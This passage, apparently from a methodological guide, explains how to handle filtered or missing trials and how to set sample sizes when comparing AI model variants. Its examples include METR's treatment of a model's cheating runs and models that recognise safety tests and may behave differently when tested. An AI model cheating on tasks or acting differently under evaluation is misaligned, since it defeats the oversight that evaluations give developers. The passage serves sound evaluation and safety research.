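Discarding the cheating runs reduced precision more than the other options did. METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve of success against task length and finding where it crosses 50%. If the model cheated in every run of a task, discarding those runs removes the task from the fit, and this happened to several long tasks. METR does not say why the lost tasks were long ones, but one plausible reason is that a model gains the most from cheating when solving the task honestly would take many steps and might fail.

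Those tasks were also the most informative. The information a run provides about the position of such a curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success on the task. This is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.0475 at p = 95%, so an evaluator would need about five runs of the easier task to learn as much as from one run of the harder one. After the cheating runs were removed, the curve relied heavily on tasks that were easy for the model, and little data remained to show where success starts to fall.

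The upper end of the first interval is 8 times the lower end, and the upper end of the second is nearly 900 times the lower. Measured in doublings of task length, the interval widened from 3 to almost 10. By the square-root rule, a random filter would have to remove around nine-tenths of the trials to cause that much widening, but a targeted loss of far fewer trials can have the same effect. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, suggests that the remaining runs barely limit how high the estimate could be.

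Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR finding the cheating, because an undetected cheating run counts as a success under all three treatments. METR also believes that how often a model cheats depends on the prompts in the agent software and the exact wording of the task instructions. Another evaluator could therefore remove different runs from the same model.

A model that rarely cheats has nearly the same time horizon however its cheating runs are treated, while GPT-5.6 Sol's varies by a factor of more than 20. Whether Sol looks slightly or vastly better than such a model therefore depends on the rule for Sol's cheating runs. METR concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on any of the three time-horizon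 figures.

### Runs in which the model mentions a test

A safety test is a poor guide to a model's behaviour in ordinary use if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. An obvious remedy is to discard the runs in which the model mentions being tested.

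The tables in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* can be used to work out what that would do. The study ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests from the FORTRESS safety dataset. A second model then checked whether each run mentioned a test and, if so, whether the supposed test was of Qwen's abilities (such as following complicated instructions) or its safety (such as refusing when it should).

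| What the run mentions | Runs | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of no stated kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |
| Total given in the study | 26,845 | 44.7% |

Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test lowers the refusal rate from 44.7% to 34.7%. Since all the requests are harmful, the model looks ten points less safe. The size of this change is specific to these 55 requests, which the researchers picked because they had produced the most test awareness.

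The total in the last row doesn't quite match the rows above it, which average 43.8%. The most likely explanation is that the total still includes 655 runs that the study dropped as too short to grade. If so, around 80% of those runs were refusals, which is plausible because a refusal can be very brief. The length filter, which looks purely technical, would then have removed mostly refusals before the filter on test awareness had any effect.

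The result also depends on how the evaluator defines test awareness. Discarding only the runs that mention a test of abilities would change the 43.8% to 43.9%, while discarding only those that mention a test of safety would lower it to 39.2%. An evaluator who used either filter could truthfully report having removed test-aware runs.

Part of the ten-point drop comes from a change in the mix of requests, because the filter removes more of the 500 runs for requests that often prompt the model to mention a test. Among the runs that mention no test, the pooled refusal rate is 34.7%, while the average of the 55 requests' separate rates is 38.8%. About six of the ten points therefore reflect a difference between runs that mention no test and all runs on the same request. The other four arise because the filter gives less weight to requests that the model tends to refuse even when it doesn't mention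 a test. An evaluator who discards test-aware runs should average the requests' separate rates, because a pooled rate will partly reflect the changed mix of requests.

### Does awareness cause refusal, or come with it?

The remaining six points still don't show that noticing a test makes a model refuse. On one run the model may happen to dwell on how dangerous the request is, which could lead it both to refuse and to say that someone must be testing it. Longer reasoning also gives a model more chances to mention a test and to find a reason to refuse.

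The evidence that test awareness causes changes in behavior comes mainly from experiments that change a model's internal activity. Abdelnabi and Salem reported in 2025 that changing the activity associated with test awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests. But such a change may act on refusal directly, because the model's internal signals for "this is a test" and "I should refuse" may overlap. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Feng, Minegishi and colleagues suppressed test awareness in one reasoning model and found that the model's written remarks about testing explained only 4–10% of the resulting fall in refusals. Refusals also fell in runs that never mentioned testing.

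That is evidence against the written remark being the main cause, at least in that model. Awareness could still have an effect without appearing in the text, and an evaluator would miss it because they can filter only on what the model writes.

The correct reading of the 34.7% depends on which account is true:

- If noticing a test causes refusals, and silent runs are unaware, the filter removes an artefact and 34.7% is closer to the refusal rate in ordinary use. (The change in the mix of requests still needs correcting.)
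- If refusals and remarks about testing have a common cause, such as attention to the danger of the request, the filter removes refusals that would also have happened in ordinary use. The model then looks less safe than it is.
- If the model often notices the test without saying so, awareness may have raised the refusal rate in the silent runs as well. In that case even 34.7% could be too high.

A mixture is quite possible, and the errors could partly cancel. The refusal rates alone cannot separate these accounts.

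### Why silence does not show that a model is unaware

Heidari and colleagues compared a signal in models' internal activity with the models' statements about being tested. To find the signal, they searched six open-weight models for a direction of internal activity that separates prompts from "a real user" from prompts from "an AI evaluator". They then checked whether it also separated real user conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the signal correctly ordered a random pair of prompts, one of each kind, more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

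Each model answered 1,000 MASK questions three times, and a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of any model's answers, even though every question came from a test. A filter based on the judge's scores would have kept nearly all the runs, whether or not the model had recognised that it was being tested.

The internal signal also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation between the two stayed below 0.19 in every layer of every model, and in four of the six models its peak was no higher than for a randomly chosen direction. Runs in which the model did not mention a test therefore did not reliably have a weak signal.

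A signal that gets 70% of pairs right is far from a dependable detector, and choosing the best layer inflates that figure. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style, so the signal might partly reflect those differences rather than whether the model recognizes a test. The results don't prove that the model was aware of the test in the silent runs, but they give an evaluator little reason to assume it was unaware.

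How often a model mentions being tested also varies between variants, including versions of the same model from different stages of training. In Olmo3-32B, the judge found at least a weak sign of awareness in 0.9% of answers from the base model, 3.4% after training on example answers, and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. A developer who filtered these checkpoints would remove nearly seven times as large a share of answers from the last as from the first. Removing those answers could shift the final version's result by at most 6.1 percentage points. The developer would still not know how many of the remaining answers came from a model that had recognised the test without mentioning it.

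## Bounds and corrections for removed trials

The outcome of a removed trial is unknown, but the trial either would have shown the event or would not have. That alone limits how far a filtered result can be from the result with all trials included.

Suppose again that an evaluator wants to know how often a variant would misbehave if it engaged with every request. With n trials started, k kept and x events among the kept ones, the worst-case bounds come from assuming that none of the removed trials would have gone wrong, and then that all of them would have:

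- lowest rate = x / n
- highest rate = (x + n − k) / n

The lowest possible rate is the all-trials rate. The highest possible rate exceeds it by 1 − r, the share of trials removed, regardless of the results of the kept trials.

Variant A misbehaved in 8 of its 80 kept trials, and filtering removed another 20, so its rate over all 100 trials lies between 8% and 28%. Variant B misbehaved in 3 of its 30 kept trials, and filtering removed another 70, so its rate lies between 3% and 73%. The difference, B minus A, is lowest when B's rate is 3% and A's is 28%, and highest when B's is 73% and A's is 8%, so it lies between −25 and +65 percentage points.

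The difference reaches these extremes only when the removed trials of the two variants are given opposite outcomes. If the same rule is applied to both, B minus A is −5 points when every removed trial counts as safe and +45 when every one counts as misbehaviour. *AMEL* used the worst case for its unreadable verdicts. To weaken its effect as far as possible, it replaced those in the baseline condition with the answer that the earlier messages favoured, and those in the other conditions with the opposite answer.

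Economists call this approach partial identification, and the limits are often called Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) describes such bounds as the limit of what can be learned from the observed data, and warns that they can be wide when much of the data is missing. For example, even with a spotless record in its 30 kept trials, B's highest possible rate would have been 70%.

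The bounds account for the unknown outcomes of the removed trials but not for sampling error. Adding sampling error widens B's range to about 1% to 81%, from the bottom of the Wilson interval around its lowest possible rate to the top of the interval around its highest. The same calculation for A gives 4% to 37%. More trials would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow the bounds.

A mild assumption can narrow the bounds a lot, but the evaluator has to defend it. If the evaluator assumes that no more than 30% of the refused trials would have gone wrong, A's rate is between 8% and 14%, B's is between 3% and 24%, and B minus A is between −11 and +16 percentage points.

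### Bounds when few trials are missing

Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, gave three models a renter's request and 120 real New York listings, and asked each model to recommend five. Lo counted a recommendation as dominated if another listing on the same list was at least as good on rent, commute and bedrooms, and better on at least one.

Of 6,840 calls, 209 (3.1%) gave no readable answer. For the cheapest model with a plain prompt, 39.0% of recommendations were dominated, with worst-case bounds of 37.8% and 41.0%. Picking listings at random would have produced dominated recommendations 55.1% of the time. The missing answers therefore can't change the conclusion that the model beat chance but still made many poor recommendations.

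The same study also shows that small losses can matter for small differences. Lo varied whether the request contained a name or mentioned a housing voucher, and found almost no effect on the recommendations. But the cheapest model lost 4.74% of its answers to requests with no such cue and 2.37% with one set of names. Between those two conditions, the observed difference in how far recommended rents exceeded the cheapest suitable ones was $5 a month. The worst-case range was −$120 to +$140. (Rents have no natural upper limit as rates do, so this range depends on the extreme values that the researcher fills in.)

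Lo argues that because every such range includes zero, the missing answers can't have produced the finding of no difference. That doesn't follow, since a range that includes both zero and $140 is also compatible with a real difference that the missing answers hid. Leaving sampling error aside, the range limits any hidden difference to about $140, much less than the roughly $700 a month by which the models overshot the cheapest suitable listings when the renter put rent first.

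*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) reports bounds alongside the ordinary scores. Its benchmark tests whether a model correctly chooses between acting on a request, asking a question, and proposing to relax an impossible constraint. The tasks come in groups of six, made up of three matched pairs. GPT-OSS-120B ran out of tokens on 185 of 8,640 tasks and left those answers unfinished.

| Decisions by GPT-OSS-120B | Unfinished answers count as wrong | Complete cases only | Unfinished answers count as right |
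|---|---|---|---|
| Single task correct | 83.5% | 85.3% | 85.6% |
| Both tasks in a pair correct | 70.1% | 73.0% | 73.5% |
| All six tasks in a group correct | 34.9% | 38.7% | 36.5% |

In the last row, the complete-case score is higher than the upper bound, so no set of outcomes for the unfinished answers could have produced it. The score leaves all 144 groups with unfinished answers out of the denominator, including 120 that were certain to fail because they already contained a wrong answer. With single trials, the kept-trials rate always lies within the bounds.

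Partial information also keeps the bounds on groups less than two points apart, even though a tenth of the groups were incomplete.

Li and colleagues use the bounds to show that unfinished answers can't account for the large gap between the score for decisions alone, 83.5%, and the score for decisions and content together, 32.6%. The second score is the share of all responses that had both the right decision and valid content, such as a workable question or repair. Finishing every answer perfectly would raise it only to 34.7%.

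### Reweighting by type of task

When many trials are missing, evaluators usually need stronger assumptions to get a useful answer. One such assumption is that, within each type of task, the removed trials would have had similar results to the kept ones. The evaluator then calculates a rate for each type and averages these rates, weighting each by that type's share of the original test.

In the example with 50 sensitive and 50 plain tasks, the cautious variant misbehaved on 6.7% of its kept trials and the compliant variant on 16%. Both misbehaved on 30% of the sensitive tasks they answered and 2% of the plain ones. Weighting the two task types equally gives the correct rate for both variants, (30% + 2%)/2 = 16%.

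The correction reduces precision because the cautious variant answered only 10 sensitive tasks, which now have to represent 50. The variant's standard error rises from 3.2 points to 7.3. If a variant answers no tasks of one type, there is no rate to reweight. Llama 3.1 came close to this in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, where it refused 58 of 60 questions about actions towards North Koreans.

The method fails if refusals within a type depend on how the trial would have gone, and the kept trials can't be used to detect the error. In the harsher version of the example, the cautious variant refuses 14 of the 15 sensitive tasks that would go wrong. Its rate on the sensitive tasks it answers is then 10%, so reweighting gives 6% instead of 16%.

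### Weighting each kept trial

Inverse probability weighting applies the same idea to individual trials. It weights each kept trial by 1 divided by the estimated chance that a trial like it passes the filter. The cautious variant answers a fifth of the sensitive tasks, so each sensitive answer counts five times. Its weighted misbehaviour count is 3 × 5 + 1 = 16, out of a weighted total of 10 × 5 + 50 = 100, which again gives 16%.

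Weighting becomes more useful when several features, such as topic, language and difficulty, predict removal. The evaluator can fit a model that predicts each trial's chance of being kept and calculate the weights from those predictions. This introduces another source of error, since a poor model gives the wrong weights.

Evaluators who run each item many times can instead measure how often a variant answers that item and weight each answer by the inverse of that rate. In the earlier example of two requests, this gives a misbehaviour rate of 27.5%, the same as retrying each request until the model answers would give. Some weights can be very large, however. If a variant answers an item once in 50 runs, that answer counts 50 times. The method also assumes that, on a given item, the model would have misbehaved as often in the runs it refused as in the runs it answered.

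*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), which tests whether models act sensibly on what they know about their own weaknesses, compared weighting with three other treatments of missing data. In its main experiment, models worked through two-part tasks. A "confident failure" occurred when a model attempted a part in one of its weak areas without help and got it wrong. Wang measured how much these failures fell when an external system, rather than the model, decided which parts the model should handle. API failures left 28% of the parts without a result.

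| Treatment of missing results | Failure rate, model decides | Failure rate, external system decides | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 64.5% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Excluded, with weighting | 64.6% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Counted as failures | 70.6% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| Bound | | | 12.3% to 77.8% |

Weighting made no difference to the estimated reduction. Wang doesn't explain why, but the arithmetic narrows down the possible reasons:

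weighted rate − kept-trials rate = covariance of weight and outcome / average weight

The covariance and the average are both taken over the kept trials. Weighting therefore changes a rate only if the trials with large weights fail more or less often than the others. Wang's tests indicated that the results were not missing completely at random, so the weights probably varied, but they must have been almost unrelated to failure.

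One plausible reason is that some models lost many more calls than others. If the analysis weights every model equally, as its averages suggest, it already corrects for these differences. Another plausible reason is that API failures often come from overloaded servers or rate limits, which have little to do with whether the model would have answered correctly.

Both figures of 72.9% rest entirely on the results that arrived, so they don't confirm each other. If the lost calls differed from those results in ways Wang did not record, both figures would be wrong by about the same amount. Counting missing results as failures is a more demanding check, but it isn't the worst case because it shifts both conditions in the same direction. Wang describes the range of 12.3% to 77.8% as "moderate", so the full worst case is presumably wider. There is good evidence for some reduction, but the size of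 that reduction is much less certain than the two matching figures suggest.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Imputation replaces each missing outcome with a guess, and a single best guess can be badly misleading. If an evaluator filled in variant B's missing outcomes with the most common outcome, as *GYROval* does item by item in one of its checks, all 70 refused trials would count as safe. The result would be 3%, the same as the all-trials rate, but the evaluator might take it for an estimate of what B would have done.

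A better method is to draw each missing outcome at random from its estimated probability. If each of the cautious variant's 40 refused sensitive tasks has a 30% chance of misbehaviour, the draws add about 12 misbehaviours to the 4 observed, which again gives a rate of 16%. This method relies on the same assumption as reweighting and fails in the same way.

Analysing the completed set as 100 real trials would treat guesses as data and understate the uncertainty. The standard error would be about 3.7 points, when the evidence supports 7.3. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling in the missing outcomes many times and including the variation between the completed sets in the interval.

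The text of a removed trial may also contain information about its missing outcome. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* considers customers who left no rating but whose chats with the company are available. It uses a language model to extract information from the chats and narrow the bounds on the average rating, without assuming that the model's predictions are correct. An evaluator could try something similar with the reasoning a model wrote before refusing, though a model may not do what it planned.

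### Trimming to the requests that both variants would answer

The methods above estimate what would happen if a variant engaged with every request. A 2009 method by the economist David Lee instead compares the two variants only on the requests that both would answer, which form a principal stratum.

Lee's method needs a monotonicity assumption. Here, it means that A would answer every request that B answers. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) sets out the steps, which for A and B are these:

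1. B answered 30% of requests. Under the assumption, A would also answer all of these, so B's rate on the shared requests is its kept-trials rate of 10%.
2. A answered 80%. Of its 80 kept trials, 30 should therefore belong to shared requests and 50 to requests that B would refuse.
3. Nobody knows which 30. At one extreme they include none of A's eight misbehaviours, and A's rate on them is 0%. At the other they include all eight, and the rate is 26.7%.
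4. B minus A therefore lies between −16.7 and +10 points.

That range is much narrower than −25 to +65, but it applies to only about 30% of the requests and still doesn't show which variant behaves better.

Splitting the trials by type can tighten the bounds, as *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains. For the cautious and compliant variants, trimming all the tasks together puts the difference between −20 and +6.7 points. Trimming the sensitive and plain tasks separately narrows this to between −11.7 and +5 points, because neither variant refused any plain tasks, so those need no trimming.

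When trials are split very finely, the calculation fails for any group with no observed outcomes on one side of the comparison, and many tiny groups can add enough noise to obscure the results from larger ones (*Partial Identification under Stratified Randomization*, 2026).

Monotonicity is often doubtful for AI models. A new variant may refuse more questions about biology and fewer about medication than the old one, so each answers some requests that the other refuses. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) identifies this assumption and the width of the bounds as the method's two main limitations. It replaces monotonicity with a weaker assumption based on probabilities, and narrows the bounds by adding an assumption about the shape of the data. If both variants faced the same items, evaluators can check monotonicity directly by looking for items that B usually answers and A usually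 refuses.

Evaluators who gave both variants the same requests rarely need trimming, because they can see which of A's misbehaviours occurred on requests that B answered. Trimming is more useful when the variants received different random samples of requests, or when an automated tester improvised each conversation.

The field experiment *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applied Lee's method to two tasks. More people produced results in the control group, so the study trimmed that group.

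| | Task A (score) | Task B (share scoring 20 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of control group trimmed | 23.7% | 29.3% |
| Estimated effect | −4.96 | +15 points |
| Lee bounds | −7.01 to −3.34 | −10 to +31 points |
| Bounds with sampling error | −8.70 to −1.62 | −25 to +47 points |

The effect on task A remains negative under the bounds, but the positive effect on task B could be an artefact of who handed in work. Monotonicity is also less clear-cut for task B, according to the study, so even these wide bounds need caution.

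### How bad the removed trials would have to be

Tipping-point analysis starts from the verdict and asks what would overturn it. Suppose an evaluator concludes that B would misbehave less than A if both engaged with every request, because the all-trials rates are 3% and 8%. B overtakes A once its 70 removed trials contain enough misbehaviour, and how much is enough depends on A's 20 removed trials:

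| Misbehaviour in A's removed trials | Tipping point for B's removed trials |
|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 5 of 70 (7%) |
| 2 of 20 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 70 (21%) |
| 20 of 20 (100%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

Above the tipping point, B is the worse variant. B misbehaved in 10% of the trials it answered, and the requests it refused may well have been riskier, so the verdict is weak. It stands only if B's refused trials would have gone unusually well or A's unusually badly. (These are tipping points for the direction of the gap. With 100 trials each, the gap between 3% and 8% could easily be chance in any case.)

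A's answers can help to judge which values are realistic. Suppose A answered all 30 requests that B answered and misbehaved on only one of them. Its other seven misbehaviours were then on the 50 requests that only A answered. If B would have behaved as A did on those 50, and neither would have misbehaved on the 20 that both refused, B's total would be 10 and A's 8, which reverses the verdict. If A had instead misbehaved on six of the shared requests, B's total would be only 5, and the verdict would stand. The weakness of this method is that it assumes B would behave like A, which the comparison is meant to test.

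*Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) recommends that medical researchers start by comparing the patients who left with those who stayed, separately for each treatment. This applies well to AI evaluations, where the comparison is between the requests each variant refused and those it answered. The paper also warns against reading a tipping point in isolation, because it depends on how many outcomes are missing and how the researchers fill them in. If B had lost only 5 trials, for instance, the verdict might hold even if B had misbehaved in all 5, but that would be because few trials were missing, and it would not show how B behaves on requests it refuses.

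Some verdicts have no tipping point, meaning that they hold whatever the missing answers contained. One example, from Lo's housing study, is that the cheapest model recommended a smaller share of dominated listings than random choice would have.

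## How many trials a comparison between variants needs

If too few trials are kept, a verdict may be due to chance even when no assumption about the removed trials could overturn it. The number of trials a comparison needs depends on the rate of misbehaviour the evaluator expects, the smallest difference that matters, the risk of error the evaluator accepts, and the share of each variant's trials that remains after filtering.

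The evaluator has to choose how large a difference the comparison should detect. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises choosing the smallest change that would alter a decision, and doing so before the results arrive. If a developer would hold back a new variant only when misbehaviour rose from 10% to 20%, the comparison needs about 200 kept trials per variant. If a rise to 12% would be enough, the comparison needs more than 3,800 per variant.

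### The two-proportion formula

The significance level, usually 5%, caps the chance of declaring a difference where none exists. At that level and the usual power of 80%, true rates of p₁ and p₂ require:

kept trials per variant = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.8416)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.8416 from the power. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed, because the formula divides by the gap squared. Dividing that number by the fraction of trials kept after filtering gives the number of trials to start.

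| True rates | Kept trials per variant | To start at 70% retention | To start at 30% retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 | 85 | 197 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 | 282 | 657 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 618 | 1,440 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 | 3,309 | 7,720 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 550 | 1,284 |

A doubling of the rate is much harder to detect when the behaviour is rare. Stricter error rates also require more trials. For a comparison of 10% with 20%, raising the power to 90% increases the number of trials needed from 197 to 263, and lowering the significance level to 1% instead increases it to 292.

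These figures are a little too low. The formula relies on the bell-curve approximation. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't use that approximation, needs about 70 kept trials in the top row instead of 59. The formula also assumes independent trials, so an evaluator who runs each item several times should multiply the figures by the design effect. The numbers of trials to start with are averages, so they need a margin too.

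### The smaller group sets the limit

When the number of kept trials is already fixed, the same formula gives the minimum detectable effect. A quick version assumes that both variants' outcomes vary as much as they would at the base rate p:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √(p(1 − p)/k₁ + p(1 − p)/k₂)

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of kept trials for the two variants. At a base rate of 10%, the formula gives 12 points when each variant has 100 kept trials. It gives 18 points when A has 80 and B has 30.

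Both results are too small, because outcomes vary more at a rate of 28% than at 10%. Allowing for this raises the 12 points to 15. For A and B, the gap that can be detected then depends on which variant is worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap, the comparison would need B's rate to be about 36% if A's is 10%, or A's to be about 31% if B's is 10%.

Most of this uncertainty comes from B, whose 30 kept trials contribute nearly three-quarters of the variance in the quick formula. Fifty more kept trials for A would lower the 18 points to 17, while fifty more for B would lower it to 13. Even unlimited trials for A would leave it at 15. A comparison with 80 and 30 kept trials is about as informative as one with 44 for each variant.

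The two variants don't need the same number of kept trials. If 70% of trials are kept for one variant and 30% for the other, keeping 197 of each means starting 282 and 657 trials, or 939 in total. Starting 470 of each takes only one more trial in total, and both variants can then be run on the same items. This leaves 329 and 141 kept trials, which are together as informative as 197 of each.

A comparison with too few trials also exaggerates the differences it detects. With 80 trials kept for one variant and 30 for the other, the observed gap has to be about 13 points to count as significant. If the true gap is 5 points, every significant result overstates it by a factor of at least two and a half.

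### A power calculation can miss the filter

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether 15 AI agents leak private information during everyday computer tasks, such as sending a manager a status update. The main study gave every agent the same 117 scenarios. The paper reports a minimum detectable effect of 11.7 points for a comparison of that size.

That figure matches the formula for comparing one measured rate with a known value. When comparing two agents, both rates are measured, so the correct figure is about 16 points. The correction doesn't change the main finding, since leakage among the runs in which the agent engaged ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

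It matters more in a follow-up, in which two agents worked through a live interface on 50 scenarios. Most runs reached the 20-step limit before finishing. Only 14 runs by Opus 4.7 and 10 by Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted as engaged. Opus leaked in 6 of its 14 and Sonnet in 8 of its 10, both higher rates than in the main study.

Goel and Gurevych report a power of at least 99.7% for both increases, which fits 50 trials per agent. With only the engaged runs, power is roughly 65% for Opus and 40% for Sonnet. Sonnet's increase, from 54 of 99 to 8 of 10, could easily be due to chance. Goel and Gurevych do warn that these samples are small and the intervals wide.

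Calculating power from an observed difference is a poor check. Jarmak explains that the calculated power rises with the observed difference, so it mostly repeats the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the variants were the same). Power is useful when the evaluator calculates it before the experiment, using the number of trials they expect to keep.

### Running the same items on both variants

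In a paired design, both variants face the same items and the evaluator compares their results item by item. This usually takes fewer trials because some items are more likely than others to make any variant misbehave, and subtracting one variant's result from the other's on each item removes that shared variation.

The number of pairs needed depends on how often the variants disagree. If only A misbehaves on a share *b* of the items and only B on a share *c*, it is approximately:

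pairs = 7.85 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

Take true rates of 10% for A and 20% for B:

| Both misbehave | Only A | Only B | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of items | 8% | 18% | 197 |
| 8% of items | 2% | 12% | 103 |
| 10% of items | 0% | 10% | 71 |

Pairing saves nearly two-thirds of the trials in the bottom row, where B misbehaves wherever A does, but none in the top row, where the variants' misbehaviour is unrelated. Miller recommends paired analysis where practical, because even unrelated models tend to have correlated scores. The power function in Chandrahas's *evalci* has a simulation mode that accounts for difficulty shared between variants, although the setting for it is only a rough guide.

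### Filtering breaks pairs

A pair is usable only if both of its trials pass the filter. If the filter keeps 70% of one variant's trials and 30% of the other's, 21% of pairs survive when the two variants' refusals are independent. The share rises to 30% if the second variant answers only items that the first also answers, and falls to zero if each variant answers exactly the items that the other refuses. In general, for retention rates r₁ and r₂, the surviving share lies between r₁ + r₂ − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of the two rates.

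This can cancel the advantage of pairing. The middle row of the table needs 103 usable pairs, which at 21% survival requires starting 491 items, while an unpaired analysis needs 470. At 30% survival, the paired design again needs fewer items, at 344.

If the variants refuse different requests, a paired comparison may well be worth the extra trials, because the pairs left after filtering cover the same requests for both variants.

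An evaluator who knows only how many trials each variant kept can put bounds on how many pairs remain. In the main study by Goel and Gurevych, Opus 4.7 engaged with about 115 of the 117 scenarios and GPT-5.4 with 68, so they have at least 66 scenarios in common. Sonnet 4.6 engaged with 99, so it has between 50 and 68 in common with GPT-5.4.

### Only disagreements count

McNemar's test is the standard test for paired yes-or-no results. It uses only the pairs in which the two variants had different outcomes. If the variants are equally good, each of these pairs is equally likely to favour either one. The test calculates how probable a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be in that case.

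*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared four official models with modified versions that other developers had made less likely to refuse. Each model attempted each of 30 security tasks with five random seeds, so each comparison had 150 pairs of trials.

The modified version of Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 21 runs and the official one in 1. The p-value of 0.000011 fits 22 pairs in which only one version succeeded, split 21 to 1, so the other 128 pairs had no effect on the result. For Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the official model succeeded 8 times and the modified version 3 times. The p-value of 0.18 fits a split of 7 to 2, plus one pair in which both succeeded.

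A comparison needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 5% level, and if there are exactly six, all must favour the same variant. With five, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, even if all five favour the same variant. This happened with Llama 3.1 8B, where the official model succeeded in 5 runs and the modified version in none. If A and B faced the same 100 requests and their refusals and misbehaviour were unrelated, they would share about 24 pairs and disagree on about four.

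For small samples, the test should use exact probabilities, as Chandrahas's software does when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. The pairs must also be independent, and five runs of the same task are not independent of each other. David and Gervais therefore added a test that treats all the runs of a task as one block, and they say the direction of the Gemma results is robust to this change.

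### More items or more runs

Miller gives a more general formula for paired designs that separates the variation between questions from the randomness in a model's answers to the same question. Running each question more times reduces only the effect of that randomness.

In one worked example, two models answer 198 questions. Increasing the answers per question from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Under the same assumptions, asking 1,980 different questions once each would take the same number of trials and lower it to about 4.2 points.

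Miller also calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions, and concludes that new evaluations should have at least 1,000. Miller states a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, which would give 727 questions, but uses a variance that corresponds to a correlation of one third. More importantly, Miller assumes that the evaluator can read the exact probability of a correct answer from the model, which removes the randomness of sampling answers. With one answer per question, scored right or wrong, the number is between 3,600 and 3,900.

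Repeated runs are the right choice when the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Across ten identical runs, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, and some variation remained even when they set the models to always pick the most likely next word.

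They calculate from that spread that, at 500 trials per pass, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 passes per agent (4,500 trials) and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 (18,000 trials). If a filter removed 30% of the trials in each pass at random, detecting a 2-point improvement would take 13 passes per agent instead of 9.

For an agent that solves about 35% of the problems, the two-proportion formula requires around 9,000 trials to detect a 2-point gap, twice the 4,500 in Bjarnason and colleagues' 9 passes over 500 problems. The formula requires more because it also accounts for chance in which problems are in the test. The 9 passes can show that one agent is better on these 500 problems, but not that it would be better on another 500 like them.

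### Many variants and small categories

At a 5% significance level, one comparison in twenty between identical variants produces a false difference. Nine variants form 36 pairs, so an evaluator who tests every pair would find 1.8 false differences on average if all nine were identical.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. If every pair of variants is compared, the number of kept trials each variant needs to distinguish a 10% rate from a 20% rate rises from 197 to 262 with three variants, 333 with five and 408 with nine. Comparing each variant only with a baseline requires fewer tests and therefore fewer trials.

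Holm's method is slightly more powerful. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Chandrahas applied it to the nine models on MMLU, where three gaps between neighbouring models, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. The ordinary calculation gives these gaps p-values between 0.017 and 0.029, so each would have passed on its own. But the other 33 comparisons passed easily, so Holm's method compared the smallest p-value of the three with 0.05/3, or 0.0167, and it narrowly failed.

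Trying several filters creates the same problem. An evaluator who compares two variants at three coherence cut-offs and reports only the cut-off that gives a significant gap has made three comparisons, even if the paper mentions one.

Splitting the results by category adds comparisons and shrinks the sample for each one. With 30 kept trials per variant in a category and a base rate of 10%, the minimum detectable effect is about 29 percentage points. Showing that the gap between variants differs between two equal-sized categories takes about four times as many trials as showing an overall gap the same size as that difference.

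Goel and Gurevych divide their 117 scenarios into groups of 75, 24 and 18, and sensibly treat differences between the groups as descriptive. With 15 agents and three pairs of groups, there are 45 possible comparisons, so the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0011. Opus 4.7 leaked in 33.3% of the 18 scenarios where private items sat next to the relevant ones, and in 9.3% of the 75 with a vague request. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.017 for that difference, which does not meet the threshold.

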